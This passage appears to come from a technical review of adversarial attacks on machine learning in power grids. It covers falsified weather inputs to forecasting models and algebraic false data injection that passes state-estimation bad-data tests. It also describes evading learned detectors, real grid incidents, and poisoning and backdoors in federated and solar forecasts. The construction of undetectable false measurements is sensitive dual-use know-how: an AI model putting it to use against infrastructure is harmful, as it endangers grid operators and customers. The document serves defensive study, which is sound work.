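| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network (LSTM) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Errors grew somewhat less in the two networks that read the hours in sequence, but still at least sixfold. Even changing the temperature inputs by at most 1 degree Fahrenheit moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts at some hours. Swiss demand in the data was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so a 3 percent reserve would usually be at most 285 megawatts.

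To estimate the effect on dispatch, Chen and colleagues simulated a system with seven generators and no network limits. The software scheduled generators using the false day-ahead forecast, then dispatched them against the real demand. When the attacker lowered the forecast, the system had to shed load on 19 of 70 days under the substitute-model attack and on 22 under the query attack. On at least 60 of the 70 days, the scheduled generators could not increase their output fast enough. Raising the forecast was less dangerous but wasted money on unnecessary generators. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

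In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on standard test networks with transmission limits. On a 14-node network, an attacker who knew the layout and could change temperature inputs by 5 degrees Fahrenheit caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days, compared with none when the forecasts were untouched. Falsifying the forecast for a single node caused load shedding on more than 40 days.

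These counts probably overstate the risk of real power cuts. The first simulated system had 11,900 megawatts of capacity, well above the highest demand, so it had enough generators but some were switched off. In both simulations, only generators scheduled the day before could run. A real operator would see demand rising above the forecast during the morning and could often start another plant before the evening peak.

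### Wind forecasts for single farms and for all of Germany

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, attacked two kinds of wind power forecasting model. The first was a set of LSTMs, one for each of ten Australian wind farms, trained on data from 2012 and 2013. Each forecast its farm's output for the next eight hours, using the farm's output over the past 12 hours and the predicted wind speeds for those eight.

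The second was a convolutional network for all of Germany. Its inputs were wind maps from the German weather service for the five hours up to the moment it forecast. The maps had 8,500 cells of 10 by 10 kilometres, and the data ran from January 2019 to June 2021.

The attacker knew both models completely and could change any wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of installed capacity. This measure squares the errors before averaging, so large ones count more.

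| Forecast | No attack | Random noise | Crafted change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single wind farms | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| All of Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

The attack on the German model would raise the typical error for a 50-gigawatt fleet from 2.6 gigawatts to 23. According to the power curve of a common German turbine, a change of 0.5 metres per second should change output by at most 10 percent of capacity. The network's forecast moved by about 40 percent, so it was responding to patterns in the maps that have little to do with how turbines work.

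Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, and a simple model supports this. If every input has the same influence on the forecast, random changes mostly cancel, and their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Crafted changes all push the forecast the same way, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A crafted change is therefore about three times as powerful as a random one when there are eight wind speeds, and about 200 times as powerful with the 42,500 wind speeds in five German maps.

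The experiment can't isolate this effect because the two models also differed in architecture, country and data. The wind-farm models also used past output, which the attacker could not change.

The attacker could also steer the German forecast towards a chosen shape, such as a steady rise or a zigzag. In one example, a wind-farm model came close to the attacker's target only when the bound was 20 times as large, or roughly 10 metres per second. The false wind speeds then had much the same shape as the forecast, which suggests the model had learned a sensible relation between wind and power. Heinrich and colleagues did not test the effect on dispatch or cost.

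### Tests on newer models

Both experiments used models that are now several years old, and the experiments have been only partly repeated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six general-purpose forecasting models of the kind that the California ISO has tried. They changed past values of the series being forecast rather than weather data. The table shows the increase in error as a multiple of the original error, averaged over several sizes of attack, so a value of 1 means that the error doubled.

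| Model | Electricity, white-box | Electricity, black-box | Solar, white-box | Solar, black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 | Not tested | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.53 | Not tested | 1.64 |

UniTS resisted the attacks best overall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks at once. TimeMoE did worse against the black-box attack than against the white-box one, although a white-box attacker knows more about the model. TimeMoE passes each input to a few of its many small sub-networks, and this switching probably disrupts the gradient that a white-box attacker uses to find damaging changes to the input. Those changes still exist, so a utility that tested TimeMoE only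 with gradient attacks would overrate its robustness.

Giving a model more history improved its accuracy when there was no attack but also gave the attacker more values to change. In one white-box test, extending the history from 128 to 512 values increased the error under attack more than sevenfold.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, falsified the weather data used by two models that forecast demand in American buildings, an LSTM and a combination of a convolutional network and an LSTM. Their attack changes only the few weather values with the steepest slopes. With ten values changed, it increased the LSTM's squared error 2.4 times as much as a standard gradient attack did, and the combined model's 3.4 times as much, so the choice of values can matter more than how many are changed.

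The researchers then used the false forecasts to plan the recovery of a simulated distribution network after a blackout. The network split into four parts that restarted separately. One part recovered as planned, but the others failed after the attacker changed four to eight values. In the worst-affected part, 81 percent of demand stayed without power. Its plan failed because demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the expected 2,822, a difference of less than 1 percent. An ordinary forecast error of that size would presumably have the same effect, so the plan's lack of margin for error was at least as much to blame as the attack.

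Kortmann (2026) found in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* that false price forecasts can also erode the profit a factory makes by shifting its electricity consumption to cheap hours. The damage depended more on the direction of the changes than on their size. A forecast that is too high by the same amount all day doesn't change which hours are cheapest, but a smaller error that swaps cheap and expensive hours moves production to the expensive ones.

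The attack on German weather maps has had less follow-up. *UniWind* (2026) tested a newer day-ahead wind model and three rivals by adding random noise to their weather inputs. Random noise had almost no effect on the German neural network either, so such tests reveal little about the effect of deliberately crafted changes.

### Getting false data into a control room

An attacker first needs access to the data. Chao and colleagues consider weather data easier to reach than SCADA measurements because it comes from outside companies, often without strong cryptographic proof of its origin. The attacker would still have to intercept the feed or break into the supplier's systems. Local forecasts are also vulnerable to falsified readings from meters at the edge of the network. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) covers this kind of attack, which can distort both the forecasts and market decisions.

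The attacker also has to learn how the model responds. Customers could query the forecasts that some companies sell as an online service, but few outsiders could query a grid operator's internal model. Training a substitute model is more practical, since operators publish their past demand. However, Chen and colleagues trained their substitute on the same data as the real forecaster, and they expect the attack to weaken with less or different data.

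Many experiments overlook the difficulty of keeping falsified inputs consistent over time. A forecasting model that runs every hour uses the predicted temperature for 3 pm in many runs. If the attacker calculates the false value separately for each run, that temperature may jump up and down between runs, which a simple check could detect. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for this kind of inconsistency and proposes a method that avoids it.

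Staff may also notice a strange forecast. The attacks on the Swiss demand forecast could lower it by more than 1,000 megawatts, about an eighth of typical demand, and a control-room operator who remembered the previous day would probably question that. But NESO's day-ahead forecast was wrong by as much as 4.1 gigawatts in July 2026 with no known attack, so staff might blame the weather for a strange forecast. A careful attacker can also keep the false forecast within a believable range. Heinrich and colleagues also tested this kind of attack, and the German model resisted it poorly.

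### What the defences cost

In adversarial training, developers calculate the most damaging change to every training example at each step and adjust the model to forecast well despite it. This reduced the German model's error under attack from 46.18 to 7.77 percent of capacity, but raised its error on ordinary days from 5.24 to 6.22 percent. If a grid operator had 50 gigawatts of wind capacity and held three times the typical error in reserve, it would need about 1.5 gigawatts more reserve for wind alone. The wind-farm models gained little. Their error under attack fell from 15.30 to 14.99 percent, while their ordinary error rose from 12.90 to 13.24 percent.

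Heinrich and colleagues trained and tested the hardened model against the same type of attack, with the same limit on how much the inputs could change, so a larger or different change might still fool it. Some attacks on individual forecasts still succeeded in their tests. A utility could avoid the loss of accuracy by using the ordinary model, running the hardened one beside it, and investigating when their forecasts diverge.

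Range checks are easy to run, but they reject only values that are implausible for the place and season, so a change of half a metre per second or one degree will pass. Checking the forecast itself could catch more. If staff also estimated German wind output from the same maps with a simple turbine power curve, false wind speeds could move that estimate by at most 10 percent of capacity, and a forecast 40 percent away would stand out. None of these experiments tested such a check.

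Comparing independent weather feeds also limits how far an attacker who controls one feed can shift the forecaster's input. Suppose three suppliers predict 24.0, 24.6 and 25.1 degrees, and the forecaster uses the middle value, 24.6. An attacker who controls the first feed can raise its value as far as they like, but the middle value will never exceed 25.1. The utility has to pay for three feeds, however, and can't rely fully on the best one. None of the experiments measured how well this works in practice.

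The feeds also have to be independent, but many weather services use the same satellites. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model, in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They changed less than 0.1 percent of its input measurements, an amount comparable to the data from one satellite, and could make it forecast false heatwaves and storms or miss real ones. In one test, they made it forecast that Hurricane Katrina would miss New Orleans.

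Even under ideal conditions, the detection tests caught fewer than 3.1 percent of the false inputs. The attack assumed full knowledge of the model, which is realistic because developers publish many such models. It also altered the combined weather grid directly, whereas a false satellite reading would first have to pass through the software that blends it with other observations. If such a false forecast reached several suppliers, their feeds would agree, and comparing them would not raise an alarm.

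When a comparison flags a feed as suspect, the utility needs a forecast that works without it. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) adapts adversarial training to this problem. Its method searches for the inputs whose absence would worsen the forecast most and trains the model to forecast without them.

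## False measurements that deceive state estimation and event classifiers

Unlike weather data, SCADA readings come from the utility's own meters, and state estimation checks them against each other, which should make false readings harder to insert. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the network well enough can get past this check. The result is algebraic and predates today's AI tools. Researchers later proposed machine-learning detectors to catch such attacks, then found ways to deceive the detectors.

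### Why the bad-data test accepts a consistent lie

The simplest version of state estimation uses a linear model of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings and *x* is the list of unknown quantities, usually voltage angles, which determine how power flows. The matrix *H* gives the reading that each meter should show for any *x*, and *e* is the list of meter errors. The software chooses the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best by least squares:

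*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

In practice, the software gives more weight to accurate meters, but this does not affect the argument. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the readings and those the estimate implies. If the length of the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold, the software reports that at least one reading is bad. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary meter noise rarely crosses it.

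Now suppose an attacker picks an error *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The estimate moves by exactly *c*, but the residual stays the same. The test only checks whether the readings agree with each other, and the false ones do because they are what the meters would show if the state of the grid had really changed by *c*.

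A small example has one unknown and three meters. Two parallel lines join two substations, and *x* is the flow on line 1 in hundreds of megawatts. Line 2 has half the impedance of line 1, so it carries 2*x*. Meter 1 is on line 1 and meter 2 is on line 2. Meter 3 is at the far end of line 1 and measures power in the opposite direction, so it should read −*x*. This gives *H* = (1, 2, −1), and the least-squares formula becomes *x̂* = (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − *z*₃)/6. For *c* = 0.1, the attacker adds *Hc* = (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) to the readings.

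| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate of *x* | Length of residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1.03 | 1.98 | −0.95 | 0.99 | 0.057 |
| With *Hc* added | 1.13 | 2.18 | −1.05 | 1.09 | 0.057 |
| With 0.3 added to meter 2 only | 1.03 | 2.28 | −0.95 | 1.09 | 0.182 |

Both attacks shift the estimate by 0.1, or 10 megawatts. With a threshold of 0.1, the software would detect the attack that changed only meter 2 but miss the one that changed all three meters.

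An attacker can use the same method to hide an overload. If line 1 has a limit of 105 megawatts but carries 110, choosing *c* = −0.1 makes it appear to carry 100. Contingency analysis then starts from the wrong flow, and the control-room operator sees no reason to act.

An attacker who controls only meter 2 can still distort the estimate, because the test has to tolerate ordinary noise. Adding 0.14 to that meter's reading moves the estimate by nearly 0.05 and leaves the residual just below 0.1. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), the longer journal version of the paper, calls this a generalized false data injection attack. In its simulations, attackers who could not construct an undetectable attack could still introduce errors this way.

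### What the attacker has to know and control

To calculate *Hc*, the attacker needs *H*, which depends on the impedance of every line and on which lines are in service. Liu and colleagues note that the layout changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected failures, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. An attacker who uses old information can be detected. Suppose line 2 in the example consists of two identical circuits and a crew has opened one of them, making the true *H* (1, 1, −1). The attacker's old values (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) then produce a residual of 0.08 on their own, which is larger than the residual from ordinary meter noise.

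The attacker must also falsify every reading that *Hc* changes. In the example, that means all three meters, but in a large network each unknown affects only the meters nearby. To move the voltage angle at a substation with three lines, for instance, an attacker might have to falsify ten readings: the meters at both ends of each line and the power injections at the substation and its three neighbours. On a simulated 300-node network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that ten meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen unknown. An attacker willing to accept any error sometimes needed only four, and an ordinary PC found such an attack in about 110 milliseconds.

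Ten meters may still be hard to reach because many are in protected substations, but the attacker can instead alter the readings on their way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced operators may notice something is wrong, and that their linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids. On a real grid, where power flow is nonlinear, adding *Hc* would leave a residual that grows with the size of the attack.

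### Detectors trained on attacked readings

The residual test cannot detect an attack of the form *Hc* at any threshold, because the attack does not change the residual. A detector therefore has to use other information, for example how the grid normally behaves. The false readings describe a state that is physically possible but may be improbable, such as heavy flow into a town at four in the morning while the flows around it are at their usual night-time level. Developers can train a neural network on many sets of normal and falsified readings to tell them apart.

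Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) write in *ConAML* that this approach became popular with researchers because it needs no new equipment on the grid and detected attacks better than earlier methods. They built such a detector for a standard test network with 39 nodes and ten generators. It used the simulated flows on the network's 46 branches as inputs and classified 98.3 percent of cases correctly.

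That figure would be less impressive in a control room. SCADA typically delivers new readings every two to four seconds. At one set every four seconds, a detector that wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of genuine readings would raise about 370 false alarms a day, while real attacks might be years apart. The researchers also simulated the falsified readings in the training data, so the detector was trained on attacks that were not designed to evade it.

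### Deceiving the detector without breaking the laws of physics

Attacking grid measurements takes more than the adversarial methods that work on weather inputs. An attacker can change each temperature in a forecast separately, but false current readings must still show the same current flowing into a junction as out of it. If one meter measures a line that splits into two metered branches, its false reading must equal the sum of the other two, or the residual test will reject it. The attacker also can't see readings from meters they have not compromised, and must finish the calculation before the next set of readings is due.

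ConAML, short for constrained adversarial machine learning, is a method for finding false readings under these restrictions. The attacker starts with false data *a* = *Hc*, which the residual test accepts but the neural network flags, and then looks for a further change *v* that makes the network classify the readings as normal. If *v* is also *H* times some list of numbers, so is *a* + *v*, and the residual stays the same.

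The attacker has no access to the utility's detector, so they train a substitute on similar data, as in the attack on the Swiss demand forecasts. They use the substitute's gradients to alter the compromised readings in small steps, making only changes that the physical constraints allow. For the readings they can't see, they generate many plausible sets of values and look for a single *v* that deceives the substitute on most of those sets.

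This would achieve little in the three-meter example, because every permitted change is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), so the attacker can only make the attack larger or smaller. A network with dozens of unknowns allows far more combinations.

Li and colleagues tested the detector against attackers who had different amounts of knowledge and had compromised 10, 13 or 15 of the 46 readings. The table gives the share of attacks that the detector caught.

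| What the attacker knows | 10 readings | 13 readings | 15 readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All readings and the detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All readings, but not the detector | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% |
| The detector, but only the compromised readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the compromised readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

The detector missed at least 71 percent of the attacks in the last row, which is the most realistic case. The calculation took between 0.13 and 0.21 seconds, well within the SCADA interval. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 98.3 percent accuracy, because the test under attack contained only falsified readings, but a detection rate this low leaves little doubt that the attack worked.

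Attackers who could see all the readings but not the detector did worse than those who could see only the compromised readings. This is probably because a change tailored to one exact set of readings exploits quirks of the substitute detector that the real one doesn't share, while a change that works for many sets of readings has to rely on weaknesses that both detectors have.

With 10 or 13 compromised readings, the physical constraints limited the realistic attacker to injecting about half as much false data as an attacker free of all constraints. With 15 readings, the difference disappeared. The size of the false data does not measure how much harm it would do on the grid.

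The residual test can also catch false readings that the neural network misses, so a utility that replaced the test with a learned detector would lose some protection. Li and colleagues tried an earlier attack, by Erba and others, in which a second neural network adjusts the false readings to resemble normal ones. The detector caught none of them, but more than 90 percent broke the physical constraints, and the residual test would have removed those.

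These results come from a small simulated network in which the attackers controlled between a fifth and a third of the readings and had training data that closely resembled the defender's. The method was at least as effective on measurements from a scaled-down but working water-treatment plant. The detector there caught between 1 and 2.3 percent of attacks in the realistic case, although its ordinary accuracy was 97.2 percent.

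### Event classifiers and synchronised sensors

State estimation works on snapshots, while an event classifier analyzes how a disturbance develops over time. It often uses data from phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that record voltage, current and frequency many times a second and timestamp each reading using a shared satellite clock. The classifier takes a short window of these signals and identifies the likely cause, such as a large load switching on, a capacitor bank switching, or a transformer adjusting its voltage. According to *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models* (2024), such classifiers can improve awareness of the grid's condition, especially as solar panels, batteries and other small sources create a need for faster monitoring and response.

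A wrong label could delay the response to a real fault or send a crew to look for one that doesn't exist. The damage could be greater where the label triggers an automatic remedy. The residual test is part of state estimation, so it does not protect a classifier that takes its signals directly from the sensors.

*Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) presents an attack on an event classifier built from a convolutional neural network, and a way to make the network more robust. Cheng, Yamashita and Yu (2022) studied adversarial attacks on deep neural networks that classify power-system events. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, explains how a black-box attack can work. The attacker groups similar recordings of disturbances, treats each group as a type of event, trains a substitute classifier on them, and uses it to design the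 false signals.

The review also notes that even in a black-box attack, the attacker has to know what each input signal means and how the classifier arranges the signals. This is difficult because different utilities may use different signals. An attacker can safely guess that a demand forecaster uses temperature, but can't guess a classifier's inputs as safely.

When a large generator disconnects, the frequency falls across the whole interconnected grid within seconds. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter the frequency it reports but not the readings at other substations. Accepting a "generator trip" classification only when several distant sensors report a frequency drop would block that attack, but it would not help if the attacker had reached the central server that collects all the signals.

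### Protected meters and knowledge of the grid's behaviour

Protecting some meters from tampering can defend against this attack, because the corresponding entries of *Hc* must then be zero. In the three-meter example, protecting one meter is enough, because each entry is a nonzero multiple of *c*, so *c* must also be zero. The attacker could still exploit the tolerance for noise, but could no longer shift the estimate by an arbitrary amount.

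In general, the utility has to protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, and the readings from those meters alone must be enough to determine the state of the grid. For the 300-node network, this means protecting about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or more than a quarter. A smaller set can still protect the unknowns that matter most, such as those around a heavily loaded line.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) could help defend against false measurements because a utility can install them where the existing meters provide too little redundancy. Adding them was originally a way to catch faulty meters, and they help against an attacker only if their readings are harder to falsify than the rest. Li and colleagues suggest placing sensors to tighten the constraints on an attacker, and expect that training a detector on adversarial examples would also help, but they left both to future work.

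Another approach uses the grid's behaviour over time. A residual test checks each snapshot separately, so it can't show whether the grid could have moved from the previous state to the current one. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, propose a detector for systems whose behaviour follows a known linear model with random disturbances. The detector makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, and there are mathematical limits on its errors.

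The limit on false alarms applies only if the attacker acts intermittently rather than at successive moments, and the detector is unlikely to miss an attack only if the attacker injects a minimum amount of energy. Small, gradual changes may therefore escape detection. The method is for control systems in general, whereas a power grid is nonlinear and its layout changes whenever a crew opens a line. A utility would therefore have to keep the model up to date, as it does for state estimation.

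### What attackers have done to real grids

An obvious objection to this research is that attackers have had much easier ways to disrupt a grid. The best-documented attacks support it.

| Attack | What the attackers manipulated | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Circuit breakers, through the companies' own control software | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours |
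| Ukraine, December 2016 | Grid equipment at a Kyiv substation, through purpose-built malware | A blackout of about 75 minutes |
| Poland, December 2025: at least 30 wind and solar sites | Firmware, files and settings of substation devices | Grid companies lost contact with the sites, but generation continued |
| Poland, December 2025: a heat and power plant | Industrial controllers, which the attackers stopped | A turbine shut down, but customers kept their supply |

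CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, bases its account of the 2015 attack on interviews with staff at six organisations, because the investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves. The attackers, who had apparently stolen valid passwords, logged in remotely to three distribution companies and opened breakers, all within 30 minutes. They also wiped computers and corrupted the firmware of communication devices to slow the recovery. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concludes that the malware found at the companies could not have caused the outages by itself. It helped the attackers get in and delayed repairs, but the attackers cut the power by operating the control systems themselves.

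A year later, attackers used software for that step. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the malware, which was built specifically to disrupt electric grids and was used in Ukraine on 17 December 2016. The attackers also tried to disable protective relays with a denial-of-service attack, which is meant to make a device stop responding. This attempt, which Dragos considers the more ambitious part of the plan, failed. Dark Reading's *First Malware Designed Solely for Electric Grids Caused 2016 Ukraine Outage* reports that staff restored power by switching to manual operation. The US government attributes the attacks in both years to the Russian state.

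The Polish attackers needed even less skill at the wind and solar sites. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity team, found in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that remote-access systems were exposed to the internet without multi-factor authentication and that controllers still had their factory passwords. On one common model, the attackers uploaded firmware with 240 bytes overwritten at its starting point, which made the controller restart endlessly. On another, they deleted all the files. The sites kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculates that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish system.

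The attack on the heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, took longer to reconstruct. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, the attackers first broke into a wind farm. From there, they used a mobile router to enter the local grid company's private data network and found a controller at the plant with a default password. They explored the plant's network for a week. On 29 December, according to staff, they switched the plant's Siemens controllers to "stop" and set a password to keep staff out.

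None of these reports describes anyone feeding false measurements to state estimation or deceiving an AI model that a grid operator or utility used. The only AI use that CERT Polska found was by the attackers, who had probably used a language model to write much of a file-destroying script. They ran the script at a manufacturing company on the same day.

This record is a good reason for a utility to replace default passwords before it buys a machine-learning attack detector. Replacing them also protects against false data, since an attacker who can't reach the meters or the communication links can't falsify the readings.

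But past attacks also make false data injection look more feasible than its requirements suggest. In Poland, the attackers controlled the devices that report to the grid companies from at least 30 sites. They broke the devices, but they might have been able to alter the readings instead. Security software blocked their final attack on a larger heat and power plant, but intruders had been there months earlier, taking screenshots and searching machines with "scada" in their names. Someone with that much time inside a control centre could also look for the network model.

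Staff quickly notice broken devices and switch to manual operation, which limits what an attacker can achieve by breaking them. False data would suit an attacker who wanted staff to make the mistake themselves. The two methods can also be combined, because silencing some meters weakens the test on the rest. If meters 2 and 3 in the example stop reporting, the estimate equals the reading of meter 1, so the residual is always zero and any false value passes.

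The lack of a public case is also weaker evidence for injections than it would be for blackouts, because a successful injection leaves no trace in the residual, and staff who acted on it might blame a bad forecast or a faulty meter. Even the shutdown at the Polish plant looked like an accident at first. Maintenance was under way that morning, and managers assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack only because it knew of similar events elsewhere.

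## Poisoned training data in forecasting and language models

A false live measurement does harm only until someone corrects it, unless it also enters the archive a utility uses to train its forecasting model. Then it can distort every forecast until staff remove it and retrain the model. An attacker can poison training data this way to make a model less accurate overall or to plant a backdoor that changes the model's output only when the input contains a trigger.

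Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, reviewed attacks on machine-learning models for the grid and found much less research on poisoning than on attacks at run time. They attribute this to the common assumption that training is secure. That assumption is hard to defend when a utility retrains a model every month on data from thousands of meters.

### How a bad record reaches the model

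Retraining usually follows a fixed routine. Software collects meter readings and weather data, fills gaps, removes outliers and adds the rest to an archive. Perhaps once a month, it trains a new model on the most recent part of the archive and puts it into service if its error is no worse than the old model's. A false record can enter at the meter, on its way to the archive, through an edit to the archive, or with data from an outside supplier. If the training data covers two years, the record will influence 24 monthly models in a row.

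The outlier filter catches only some of these records. *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, by Jiao, Tang and colleagues, points out that extreme values are easy to identify but carefully designed changes can escape detection. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) demonstrated this on data from a 2012 forecasting competition. They corrupted demand forecasting models even though an outlier detector screened the training data.

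Liang and colleagues mainly targeted multiple linear regression, which predicts demand as a weighted sum of inputs such as temperature. They derived a formula that estimates how poisoning will change the weights, which let them compare many possible changes to the data without retraining the model each time. They then adapted the formula to attack neural networks. According to Agah and colleagues, the attack worked whether it altered past demand, past temperatures or both.

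### A slow bias that passes the filter

An example with invented numbers shows how a filter can miss a large error. Suppose demand at a substation averages 100 megawatts at 6 pm on working days, and single readings typically differ from this by about 4 megawatts. The filter rejects any reading that differs by more than 12 megawatts from the average for the same hour over the previous four weeks. True demand stays the same, but the meter begins to read too high, by half a megawatt in the first week, one megawatt in the second, and so on.

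The filter's baseline rises with the readings. On average it lags them by two and a half weeks, or 1.25 megawatts, so the gap the bias creates is only about a tenth of the filter's limit. A sudden error of 20 megawatts would almost always exceed the limit. The table assumes that the utility trains a very simple model that forecasts the average of the last 12 weeks.

| Weeks since the bias began | Error in the latest readings | Gap the bias adds at the filter | Error in the retrained forecast |
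| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6 MW | 1.25 MW | 3.25 MW |
| 24 | 12 MW | 1.25 MW | 9.25 MW |
| 40 | 20 MW | 1.25 MW | 17.25 MW |

After 40 weeks the model forecasts about 117 megawatts, although customers will use 100. An ordinary accuracy check won't reveal this error, because it compares the forecast with readings from the same meter. Those readings now average 120 megawatts, so the forecast appears to be about 3 megawatts too low. Separate meters on the lines into the substation would expose the error.

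An attacker could cause this pattern, but so could a meter that is losing its calibration. The damage is also local. On a 10,000-megawatt system, a 17-megawatt error would be small compared with ordinary forecast errors, so an attacker would have to bias many meters to distort a national forecast this way.

### When many sites train one model

Household meter readings can reveal when people are at home, so some researchers propose training forecasting models without collecting the readings in one place. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to every site. Each site trains it on its own data and returns only the updated parameters. The server averages these into a new shared model and repeats the process. Because the server never sees the data, it can't check it for errors.

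Simple averaging gives every site some influence over the result. If nine honest sites return a value of 10 for some parameter and a hostile site returns 60, the average is 15. The median would still be 10. Many defences replace the average with a statistic similar to the median.

Qureshi and others showed in 2022 that simple attacks, such as adding noise, could substantially reduce the accuracy of a federated demand forecast. In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) tested stronger attacks on half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes. They paired the homes and made one in each pair hostile, so the attacker controlled half the sites. Some attacks added random noise to the hostile homes' data, while others used a neural network to craft more damaging changes.

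The table shows how much the forecast error rose in the honest homes at the strongest setting. For the backdoor, the attacker altered only data from 10:30 to 12:30, and the figures cover only those hours.

| Forecast | Poisoning, random | Poisoning, crafted | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, crafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | 20% | 46% | 14% | 9% |
| Solar output | 41% | 131% | 18% | 48% |
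| Demand minus solar | 27% | 27% | 24% | 26% |

These figures come from a stress test, since a real scheme would have far more than two sites in a group and the changes at the strongest setting were very large. If the researchers scaled the data to run from 0 to 1, as is common, a change of up to 0.9 covers nearly the whole range, and a basic check for solar output at night would catch some of the changes. But crafted poisoning at a third of that strength still raised the solar forecast error by 41 percent. The backdoor is also weak because its trigger is the time of day. The attacker can't choose which day it acts, and a chart of the error by hour would reveal it.

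Sievers and colleagues report that three defences substantially reduced the damage: enlarging the groups from two homes to five, giving less weight to sites whose models did badly on trusted data, and letting each honest home retrain the shared model on its own readings.

Removing the central server may also help. Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting*, compared the usual arrangement, which has a central server, with one in which sites pass models directly to each other. On three sets of hourly demand data, the average error under attack was 6.1, 18.5 and 10.2 percent with a server, and 0.5, 4.3 and 0.7 percent without one. A likely reason is that each site trains a neighbour's model on its own data after receiving it, which partly undoes the poisoning.

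Other defences change how the server combines the sites' models. The *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) gives more weight to sites that have performed well. Its developers claim a 98.62 percent reduction in aggregation error under poisoning, though this figure measures the combining step, not the effect on customers. *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2025) proposes discarding the largest and smallest updates, then shows that an attacker can get past such rules with updates of ordinary size. It also notes that trimming each parameter separately can miss many small changes that do harm together.

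### Backdoors in solar forecasts and fault detectors

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast the output of small solar and wind generators a day ahead. They designed the backdoors to cause the forecast errors that would most disrupt the grid, rather than just large errors as in earlier attacks. They then used the forecasts in three scheduling tasks on four simulated distribution networks with 13 to 123 nodes.

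Without the trigger, the poisoned model was nearly as accurate as a clean one. On the 33-node network, for example, its average error was about 6 percent higher. With the trigger, the cost of running the networks averaged 18.5 percent above the minimum possible in the task of scheduling batteries and purchased power, compared with 1.3 percent for a clean model. In a voltage-control task, the share of readings outside the safe range rose from 0.12 to 0.80 percent.

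In one case, the triggered model forecast too much solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough beforehand. The network had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt electric-car charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed the network could not interrupt charging, the scheduling software found no workable solution.

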